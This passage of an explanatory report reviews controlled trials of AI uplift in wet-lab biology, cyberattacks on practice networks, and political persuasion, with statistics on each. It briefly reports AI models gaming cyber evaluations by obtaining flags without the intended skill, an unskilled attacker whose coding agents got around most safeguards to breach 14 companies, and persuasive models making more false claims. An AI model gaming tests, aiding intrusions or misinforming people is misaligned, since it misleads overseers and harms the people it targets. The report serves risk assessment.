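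This analysis is post hoc, meaning that the researchers had not planned it before the trial but turned to it because successes were rare. Post hoc results deserve less trust because researchers can pool data in many ways and may settle on one that happens to show an effect. Hong and colleagues reduced this danger by comparing four models and choosing the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting. The other three gave broadly similar overall estimates. The small number of tasks is a harder problem to fix, because the "typical task" is an extrapolation from only five.

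The upper limit of 2.62 also applies to a single task, and a real project has many. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.42³, or about 2.9. The trial showed no sign of such compounding, as the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an upper limit of 2.35. But we can't tell from the trial what would happen over a longer chain of tasks.

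Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17). The steps are not independent evidence, because if a few more people in one group start a task, that group will probably stay ahead at most of the later steps. A model that accounts for how far each person got gives a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped, depending on the task. Faster progress could matter for an attacker who has more than eight weeks, since someone who reaches a late step may eventually finish.

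### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

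| Median forecast | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Chance alone could explain the error in the overall forecast for people without AI, but not the error for people with it. Five successes among the 76 people without AI are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the forecast of 12% was reasonable. Four successes among the 77 people with AI are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, which is well below the forecast of 27% and also below the superforecasters' 16%. Virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in both groups, but the ratio between their two forecasts, 1.3, is almost the same as the pooled model's estimate for the core tasks. They may therefore have judged AI's contribution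 better than the other forecasters did.

The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. When 65 of the respondents learned the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, the median would rise to 0.7%. So respondents thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk of such an outbreak, presumably because much else has to happen before a laboratory skill leads to one.

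They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models and 11% in a repeat in 2030.

### Why AI didn't help more

The models in the trial had already outscored most virologists on the VCT. Several factors could explain why so few people succeeded with the models' help, and more than one may apply.

Participants may have lacked tacit knowledge, but this explanation doesn't fit the results for individual tasks well. In its favor, a model can describe how to keep cells free of contamination, but a novice may learn more from watching someone do it, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. However, a mentor usually teaches people to grow cells, because the work requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy. More than half of the control group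 managed it without a mentor, and it was the task where AI's benefit was clearest. The AI group did slightly worse than the control group at cloning, even though an important part of that work is choosing the right materials, which people can do at a computer.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick, plausible answers that were wrong. The trial's records support his account, since people with AI submitted their first request for cloning materials sooner than people without it but were no quicker to request the correct ones. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed people from Cold War bioweapons programmes, told the same newspaper that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

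Participants may also have used the models poorly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Luca Righetti, another senior author, argues in an essay for METR (2026) that the trial may underestimate what people could do after more practice or with tools that other companies build around the model.

However, people who used AI more were not clearly better at growing cells. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. This comparison is weak evidence because the amount of use is a poor measure of skill, and people who are stuck may ask more questions. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that heavier users had much better odds of success. Participants who had AI seemed somewhat disappointed with it. Between the second week and the last, they became less convinced that it was helping, while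 participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

There were so few successes that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but that doesn't explain why only 5% of people with AI completed the core tasks.

### Wrong choices before the laboratory work began

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They used chat logs and laboratory notebooks to find out where people in the AI group had gone wrong in the cloning task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. This step requires no manual skill, so a good model should be able to help.

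Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis recorded 56 of them as having requested the correct ones. On those figures, only 12 of the 56 (21%) who had the right materials made the right product, which makes a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt, and found that 27 people had used a wrong combination, including the four whom the original analysis had already counted as wrong. Another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 people, whose last attempt could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

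This 41% is an upper estimate of how often the AI group would have succeeded at the practical work if everyone had chosen correctly. The other 31 people may have been less careful or less able than those who chose correctly, and so would have succeeded less often.

If all 60 people had chosen correctly and succeeded at a rate of 41%, roughly 25 of the 77 people with AI (32%) would have completed the cloning task, 1.75 times the control group's rate of 18%. If the 31 people who chose wrongly had instead chosen correctly but succeeded only half as often as the others, the AI group's rate would have been about 24%, or 1.3 times the control group's. Better advice at this stage could therefore have turned the AI group's small deficit into a moderate advantage, but probably not a fivefold one.

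The reanalysis covers only the AI group, so it doesn't show that AI led people to wrong choices more often than the internet did. People in the control group had to make the same choices, and some of them presumably also chose wrongly. To compare the groups fairly, someone would have to check the control group's notebooks in the same way.

Even so, the finding weakens the argument that novices will fail for lack of tacit knowledge however good models become. Among people in the AI group who requested materials for cloning, more than half of those who failed had made a wrong choice that better advice could have prevented. The practical work was still a serious obstacle, since at least 17 of the 29 people who chose correctly failed to finish.

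### Would newer models do better?

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that mid-2025 models made in the trial. The older models were also much more likely than the newer ones to go wrong when a participant wrote a poor prompt. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find more uplift. Torres likewise told Hindustan Times in May 2026 that newer models appeared less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences.

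If correct choices had allowed 18 to 25 people in the AI group to succeed at cloning instead of 12, and success at all three core tasks had risen in proportion, 8% to 11% of the group would have completed all three instead of 5%. The forecasters' median of 7% for a trial with 2026 models may therefore be a little low. The calculation leaves out any improvement in the models' advice on practical work, which could raise the figure further.

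Newer models still struggle with some decisions that laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from real drug discovery and genomics projects. (LabBench is a different test from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench.) For each decision, the agent received the laboratory's records up to that point and had to choose the next step. LabBench scored its answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

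The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't, so the same model may be much more useful to the scientist. The scores may also be somewhat harsh, since a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the only sensible one.

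Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. It should be more informative than any reanalysis, because correct advice matters only if novices can get it from a model and put it into practice.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues was much smaller and easier. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. The work took about three days. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an older OpenAI model, and the other five could use only the internet.

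On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the difference came on the second day, when three of five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the four remaining people without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had completed the task.

These numbers are too small to show much. If AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as three to one in its favour would occur about 26% of the time, and one at least as large as the gap after two attempts would occur 50% of the time. Some participants also complained that reading the model's long, detailed answers slowed their work.

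The experts in the room also affected the result. They helped participants who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to write another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. In the Active Site trial, nobody could ask a person for help. Two of the four people without AI who failed at first at Los Alamos succeeded after this guidance and a second try, a count inferred from the totals of one and three. The pilot can't separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of practice, but it raises the possibility that a little human help can replace much of what a model offers. For a threat model, it therefore matters whether an attacker knows someone with laboratory experience.

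### AI models that direct skilled workers

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio that tested whether GPT-5 could improve a standard cloning procedure. The model proposed changes, trained scientists carried them out and reported the results, and the model used the results to propose more changes. The final procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA.

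In the Active Site trial, participants with AI did worst, relative to the control group, at this same kind of work, and they had GPT-5 for the last two weeks. One likely reason for the contrast is that OpenAI's scientists could carry out instructions reliably. Another is that bad advice did less harm in their experiment, because they could test dozens of suggestions and needed only one good one. They tried 44 variants of one stage over five rounds and 13 of another in a single round, and kept what worked best. When they retested the eight most promising of the 44, many showed smaller gains than before. A novice who follows a single wrong suggestion may lose days of work without learning what went wrong.

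The 79-fold gain also does not measure uplift, because there was no control group to show how much the same scientists would have improved the procedure without GPT-5 if they had run as many experiments. Most of the gain came from a simple change in handling, but part came from a combination of ingredients that OpenAI believes was new.

If robots could do the practical work, an attacker's lack of manual skill might matter less. In OpenAI's experiment, a robot carried out both the standard procedure and an early version of GPT-5's improved one. The improved version did 2.1 times as well as the standard one when the robot did the work, compared with 2.4 times when humans did. But the robot produced about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the humans. A robot like this could help researchers compare procedures, but it was still a poor substitute for a skilled worker.

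In a larger project, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the companies ran more than 36,000 experiments over six months and reduced the cost of making a protein to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. People chose the goal and set the limits, GPT-5 designed the experiments in detail, and the automated laboratory carried them out. The largest improvement came when GPT-5 gained access to the internet and data analysis tools, but the human team improved some of the materials at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the model.

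Both projects show that a model can contribute useful ideas when it works with skilled people and well-equipped laboratories. They provide little evidence about novices, and without control groups, they can't show how much better experts do with AI than without it.

### The missing trials of experts

By May 2026, no published laboratory trial had measured how much AI helps experts. Anthropic's trials with biologists assessed only written plans and protocols. This matters because experts may be able to use a dangerous capability much earlier than novices can. They know what to ask, can recognise some of the bad advice, and already have the practical skills. Developers who wait for novices to succeed in a trial could miss an earlier period in which the same model helps experts overcome their remaining obstacles.

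Past attackers also had expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attempted biological attacks in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific training. US investigators concluded that a researcher at an army biodefence laboratory had sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

The main argument for continuing to study novices is that there are far more of them than trained biologists. Suppose a country has 1,000 untrained people for every trained biologist, and the same small share of each group wants to cause mass deaths. If AI raised a malicious biologist's chance of success by 10 percentage points, an increase of only 0.01 points for each malicious novice would add as much risk. No feasible trial could detect such a small effect. But the number of novices doesn't matter if, with or without AI, they have practically no chance of completing the whole project, which includes getting the materials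 and laboratory that Hong and colleagues provided to participants.

In the Active Site trial, nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, five of them without AI. Righetti told Hindustan Times that this success should not be ignored. But they did the tasks separately, and Active Site considers the harmless virus simpler to build than influenza. Torres says researchers still lack good data on whether AI most helps people with laboratory experience or people who are especially skilled at using AI. A trial that recruited both groups could help answer this.

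Trials of experts would need different outcome measures. Most experts can already complete a standard procedure, so AI could do little to raise their success rate. Researchers could instead measure how long the work takes or how often it fails, or set a problem with no known solution. An unsolved problem would be closest to the danger of new weapons, but it is the hardest to score. METR also notes that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices and that research with possible harmful uses needs closer oversight.

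Experts also differ greatly. Researchers can account for this with a crossover trial, in which each participant does two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and half of the participants start with AI. Researchers then compare each participant's two results. For a numerical outcome such as working time, a crossover trial needs about (1 − *r*)/2 times as many people as a trial with two separate groups, where *r* is the correlation between the same person's results on the two tasks. If *r* is 0.6, a trial that would otherwise need 100 experts needs only 20. The main weakness, as in the alternating design of Zhang and colleagues, is that people who start with AI may use what they learned from it in the task without it.

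According to METR, staffing is a bigger obstacle to laboratory trials than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it required the full attention of four people for more than a year. Adding another model costs relatively little once researchers have recruited the participants.

A trial with experts would still have to use harmless substitutes for the most dangerous work. Hindustan Times reports that making parts of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Published trials have not tested whether AI helps people make a disease-causing virus or bacterium, or sustain production long enough to make a weapon.

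## Cyberattack trials, and the same tasks given to AI agents

Unlike growing cells, breaking into a computer network takes place entirely on a computer. An AI model with suitable tools can therefore attempt the whole attack, and software can check whether it succeeded, so evaluators can test this skill without recruiting anyone. They can use practice targets where a break-in harms nobody.

Many of these targets come from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, which students and security professionals enter to practise their skills. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format. Competitors receive a description of each challenge, and either files to analyse or a small online service to examine. They earn points by finding and exploiting a built-in weakness to obtain the "flag", often a secret string of text,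 and submitting it. A flag is practically impossible to guess, so a computer can mark the answer at once, whereas the attack plans in the written trials needed panels of experts, who often disagreed.

A single CTF challenge usually tests a narrow skill. A cyber range, a practice network of simulated computers, tests whether an attacker can combine many skills to reach a goal deep inside the network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

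### RAND's trial with chatbots

AISI also commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and more technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half had no AI, and the other half could use leading chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack on a practice system.

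On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most estimates of uplift in chain completion were not statistically significant.

An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but the trial may have been too small to confirm it. If half the participants were novices, there would be about 39 novices in each group. If AI raised their true success rate from 40% to 58%, a one-sided 5% test would detect that effect only about half the time. The 13-point gap between the estimated gains for novices and technical participants is even less certain. With groups of that size, its margin of error would be about 31 points either way, so it is weak evidence that AI helps novices more.

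Almost everyone failed the harder chains, so those results could show little about the size of any uplift. They did provide some evidence for ruling out a risk, since eight hours with a 2025 chatbot was not enough for these participants to complete a difficult attack.

Novices benefited most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave novices the basic skills or the motivation to keep going. But fewer people presumably reached the later questions, so the trial was less likely to detect a benefit there. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences were not statistically significant either. These figures also leave out everyone who failed, and AI may have changed who succeeded.

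Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker with an unrestricted model might have lost less time to refusals.

A smaller study found a clearer benefit by measuring partial progress. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues recruited 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight simple tasks. ("Script kiddies" are unskilled attackers who rely on code they could not write themselves.) Participants with code written by mid-2025 models got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, also found a benefit, but it was not statistically significant.

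Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers gained most, closing 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. If the researchers ranked people by their results without AI, some of this gain may be regression to the mean. People who do badly once, partly through bad luck, tend to do better next time even without help.

### The same challenges, given to an agent

RAND published its trial on May 28, 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had solved all the same challenges, each in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

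| | RAND's trial | RAND's re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of August 2025 and some older ones | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Form of AI | Chatbot | Agent that runs commands itself |
| Who did the work | Participants | The agent, with minimal oversight |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | The agent solved all of them |

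Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the month after the trial ended. The trial was a fair test of 2025 chatbots, but its evidence that novices with AI could not carry out difficult attacks was out of date by the time RAND published it. Anyone who used that evidence to judge the danger in May 2026 would have been misled.

The models were newer, an agent had replaced the chatbot, and no participant was doing the work. Someone using a chatbot has to understand its advice, enter the commands, notice what matters in the output and report back, whereas an agent can run a command, read the result and try something else without waiting for anyone. Because all three changes came together, RAND's comparison can't show how much each contributed. To find out, researchers could give the same new model to some novices as a chatbot and to others as an agent.

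Tang and colleagues came closer to separating these factors. They ran a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges and gave participants a chat assistant that offered three Claude models. They also gave the challenges to autonomous agents running the same models. The best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. It was the best of 12 combinations of agent software and model, so luck may have played a part, but two others would have placed third and fifth.

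An agent could thus outperform most teams of people without a newer model. But the model also mattered, since the score fell to 1,100 when the same agent software ran the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5. RAND's result therefore probably came from both the newer models and the switch to an agent.

### Why the re-test does not measure uplift

RAND's re-test had no novice participants and no control group. It measured what an agent could do when researchers started it, but uplift also depends on whether novices could start it themselves. Suppose that almost no novices can complete a difficult chain without AI, and that the agent always succeeds once someone has installed it and given it a suitable prompt. The uplift would be close to 90 percentage points if 90% of novices could install and prompt the agent well enough, but close to 30 points if only 30% could. Sperisen and colleagues think, plausibly,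 that installing the software is a rapidly shrinking barrier, partly because a chatbot can explain how to do it, but they didn't test this.

The re-test is still strong evidence about the skill an attacker needs. When an agent can complete a whole task from a simple prompt, the user's lack of technical knowledge matters much less. A virology benchmark can't support the same inference, because someone who gets good advice from a model must still do the laboratory work.

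A practice challenge leaves out other things a criminal has to do, such as choose a target, avoid getting caught and find a way to profit. A model may also be less likely to refuse to help with a legitimate exercise than with an attack on a real company.

A case from June 2026 suggests that these obstacles don't always stop unskilled attackers. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes how researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server the attacker had used. The attacker often gave only vague instructions, left the agent to work out the details, and easily got around most of its safeguards. This is better evidence of real harm than any practice challenge, but it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, because investigators are more likely to find an attacker who breached 14 companies than one who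 gave up. They also can't know what this attacker would have managed without AI.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. Evaluators who want to compare models need to restore the target between runs, or a later model may get credit for an earlier one's work. An attacker on a real network could likewise build on an earlier break-in that the owner had only partly cleaned up.

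### People and AI in competitions

The largest comparison of people with and without AI comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition held in November 2025 by Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking challenges. It had 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the analysis covered 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight and 958 human-only teams. It excluded teams that never attempted a challenge.

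Across all these teams, those with AI had 3.2 times the solve rate of those without it. Among the top 5%, the solve rate was 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the advantage was largest, at 3.89 times, for mid-level teams on medium-difficulty tasks, and that elite teams with AI worked about four times as fast as those without it.

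Teams chose whether to enter with AI, so the comparison was not randomized, although Hack The Box calls it controlled. A team able to connect an AI agent to the competition probably had more skill or commitment than the average entrant, and some of the 3.2-fold advantage may reflect that difference rather than the AI. The smaller ratio among top teams fits this explanation, because the best human-only teams are also skilled and committed, but it could also mean that AI helps experts less.

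The claim that AI hinders beginners has a similar weakness. Lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. But this comparison groups teams by how well they did, so a weak team that AI had greatly helped would have moved up the rankings and out of the comparison. RAND's random assignment is a better way to study beginners, and its results weakly suggest a benefit.

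Chat logs from Tang and colleagues' competition help explain why people get less out of a model than an agent does. The researchers studied 41 of the 95 competitors and collected 2,299 messages from 38 of those 41. Before the event, most participants said they wanted to understand the AI's commands before running them. But the median time between receiving a command or code and replying with its output was 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. Many did little more than pass text between the model and the computer, which an agent can do faster.

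When people did contribute, their knowledge mattered. Stronger competitors told the model what they had noticed and which explanations seemed likely. Weaker ones often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution, then asked again if the first answer failed. Participants with more experience of using AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they took to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. Novice AI users accounted for 91% of the logged errors caused by safeguards, partly because they phrased their requests badly.

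Tang and colleagues suggest that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. But they measured AI skill by the number of security challenges a person said they had solved with AI, which also reflects security experience. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the assistant helped overall.

Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that human teams led on completeness at the NeuroGrid competition, while AI teams led on speed. It also reports that the number of teams solving every challenge in another series of competitions rose from two in 2024 to 15 in 2026. Better AI may have contributed to this rise, but the challenges and the entrants also changed.

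### Saturated challenges and time limits

CTF challenges have lost much of their value as a test of the best models. No model could solve AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. RAND's re-test suggests that its challenges are also close to saturation, since two models released within weeks of the trial could solve the ones that almost everyone had failed.

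AISI tries to get more information from its narrow tasks by comparing them with the time a human expert would need. If a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert one hour, and less often on longer ones, its 80% time horizon is one hour. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of almost sixfold a year. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that it was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year.

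The method stops working when models succeed at nearly every task. AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Its success rate never fell to 80%, so the tests could not measure its time horizon.

AISI has kept such comparisons possible by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. However, results under the limit understate what models can do for an attacker who can pay for more tokens.

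Automatic marking can also pass a model that obtained the flag without using the skill the evaluators meant to test. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to examine how a model succeeded before treating its score as a measure of hacking skill.

### A hardened practice network

Cyber ranges stayed difficult for longer than CTF challenges, but models are now solving the ranges too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model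 released in 2026 would solve it.

Mathur gives the number of runs on Zero Energy in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and AISI reported the earlier results in its work on time horizons.

| Practice network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
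| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of reliability under these conditions. If the model's true success rate were below 78%, it would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models still differ in speed and cost on Zero Energy, but their success rates are already at the maximum.

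The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and a setup error let them reach internal systems from their starting point that AISI had meant to block off, although they still had no login details. The network had automated protection but no security team, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows defences because they did not work well in the simulation. However, AISI thinks a larger budget, better agent software or human guidance could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

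Testing models without safeguards matters even if their public versions have them, because other developers release open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. AISI found that these models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to match GPT-6 Astra during 2027.

Real networks can also be easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy. Many have old systems and weaker security, but some have staff who would notice the intrusion and respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's caution that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The NCSC still considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own.

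### Active defenders and their use of AI

Avoiding detection may be a separate obstacle for models that are otherwise strong attackers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% on narrow challenges in two areas, simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting software flaws. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 94% and 85%. But on evading detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. A test without defenders would miss this weakness, and an average across all three areas would partly hide it.

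Sperisen and colleagues therefore want evaluations to include people who can detect an attack and respond to it. Such tests cost more, and a model might beat an inexperienced team but lose to an excellent one, so evaluators would need to test it against several teams or report the defenders' skill. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

An alternative is a contest in which each side attacks the other's systems while protecting its own. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) uses this format because ordinary CTF challenges do not measure defence. It also requires defenders to keep their services running, which stops them from winning by switching them off.

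Even a test with active defenders can overstate the effect of AI if only the attacker has it. Suppose attackers take 10 days to exploit a newly published flaw and a company takes 8 days to fix it. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the company is exposed for 3 days. If AI also cuts the company's time to 4 days, the company still fixes the flaw a day before attackers can exploit it. An attack-only test would show the same doubling of speed in both cases.

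An uplift study could test whether AI helps defenders this much. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) proposes a controlled experiment in which people repair security flaws with and without AI. The researchers expect that AI will save time but produce less secure repairs, and that participants will still consider it helpful. They plan to measure how long each repair takes and how well it withstands security tests, because a faster repair doesn't help a company if attackers can still get in.

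## Experiments on persuasion, manipulation and emotional harm

When the risk is to the person talking to an AI system, the outcome to measure is a change in that person's beliefs, behaviour or wellbeing. A fixed set of questions can test whether a model knows persuasion techniques or will agree to use them, but nobody's mind changes during such a test. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues consider benchmarks insufficient for this reason.

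Experiments are also much easier to run here than in biology. Participants often need only a web browser and about ten minutes, so researchers can recruit thousands, whereas the largest laboratory trial had 153. Researchers can also measure effects on political opinions directly instead of finding a harmless substitute.

### Political persuasion by 19 models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated their agreement again. The AI conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

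The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 points |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
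| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 points |

A model's size affects its persuasiveness less than how developers train and instruct it. Grok-3, which probably took the most computing power to train, was less persuasive than the newer version of GPT-4o. Picking the best replies from a model small enough for a laptop raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. But a version of GPT-4o picked the replies, so the whole system would not have fitted on a laptop.

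The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but they also tended to make more false claims in those cases. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

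### Expert persuaders as the baseline

A political campaign can also hire people to change minds, so human persuaders are a natural baseline. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to chat with an AI model or a human, without telling them which. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and the debaters had three weeks' notice of the task.

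| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Change in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI models | – | about 13 points |

AI adds about 6 points per conversation for a campaign that would otherwise pay canvassers, and the full 13 points for one that couldn't afford any.

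AI's advantage came largely from its speed. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The advantage might therefore be smaller in spoken conversation, where a model can't deliver 300 words at once.

AI also did better than human canvassers when money was at stake. In the fourth experiment, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

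### From opinions to actions

Most persuasion studies measure only opinions, which may be a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. AI conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

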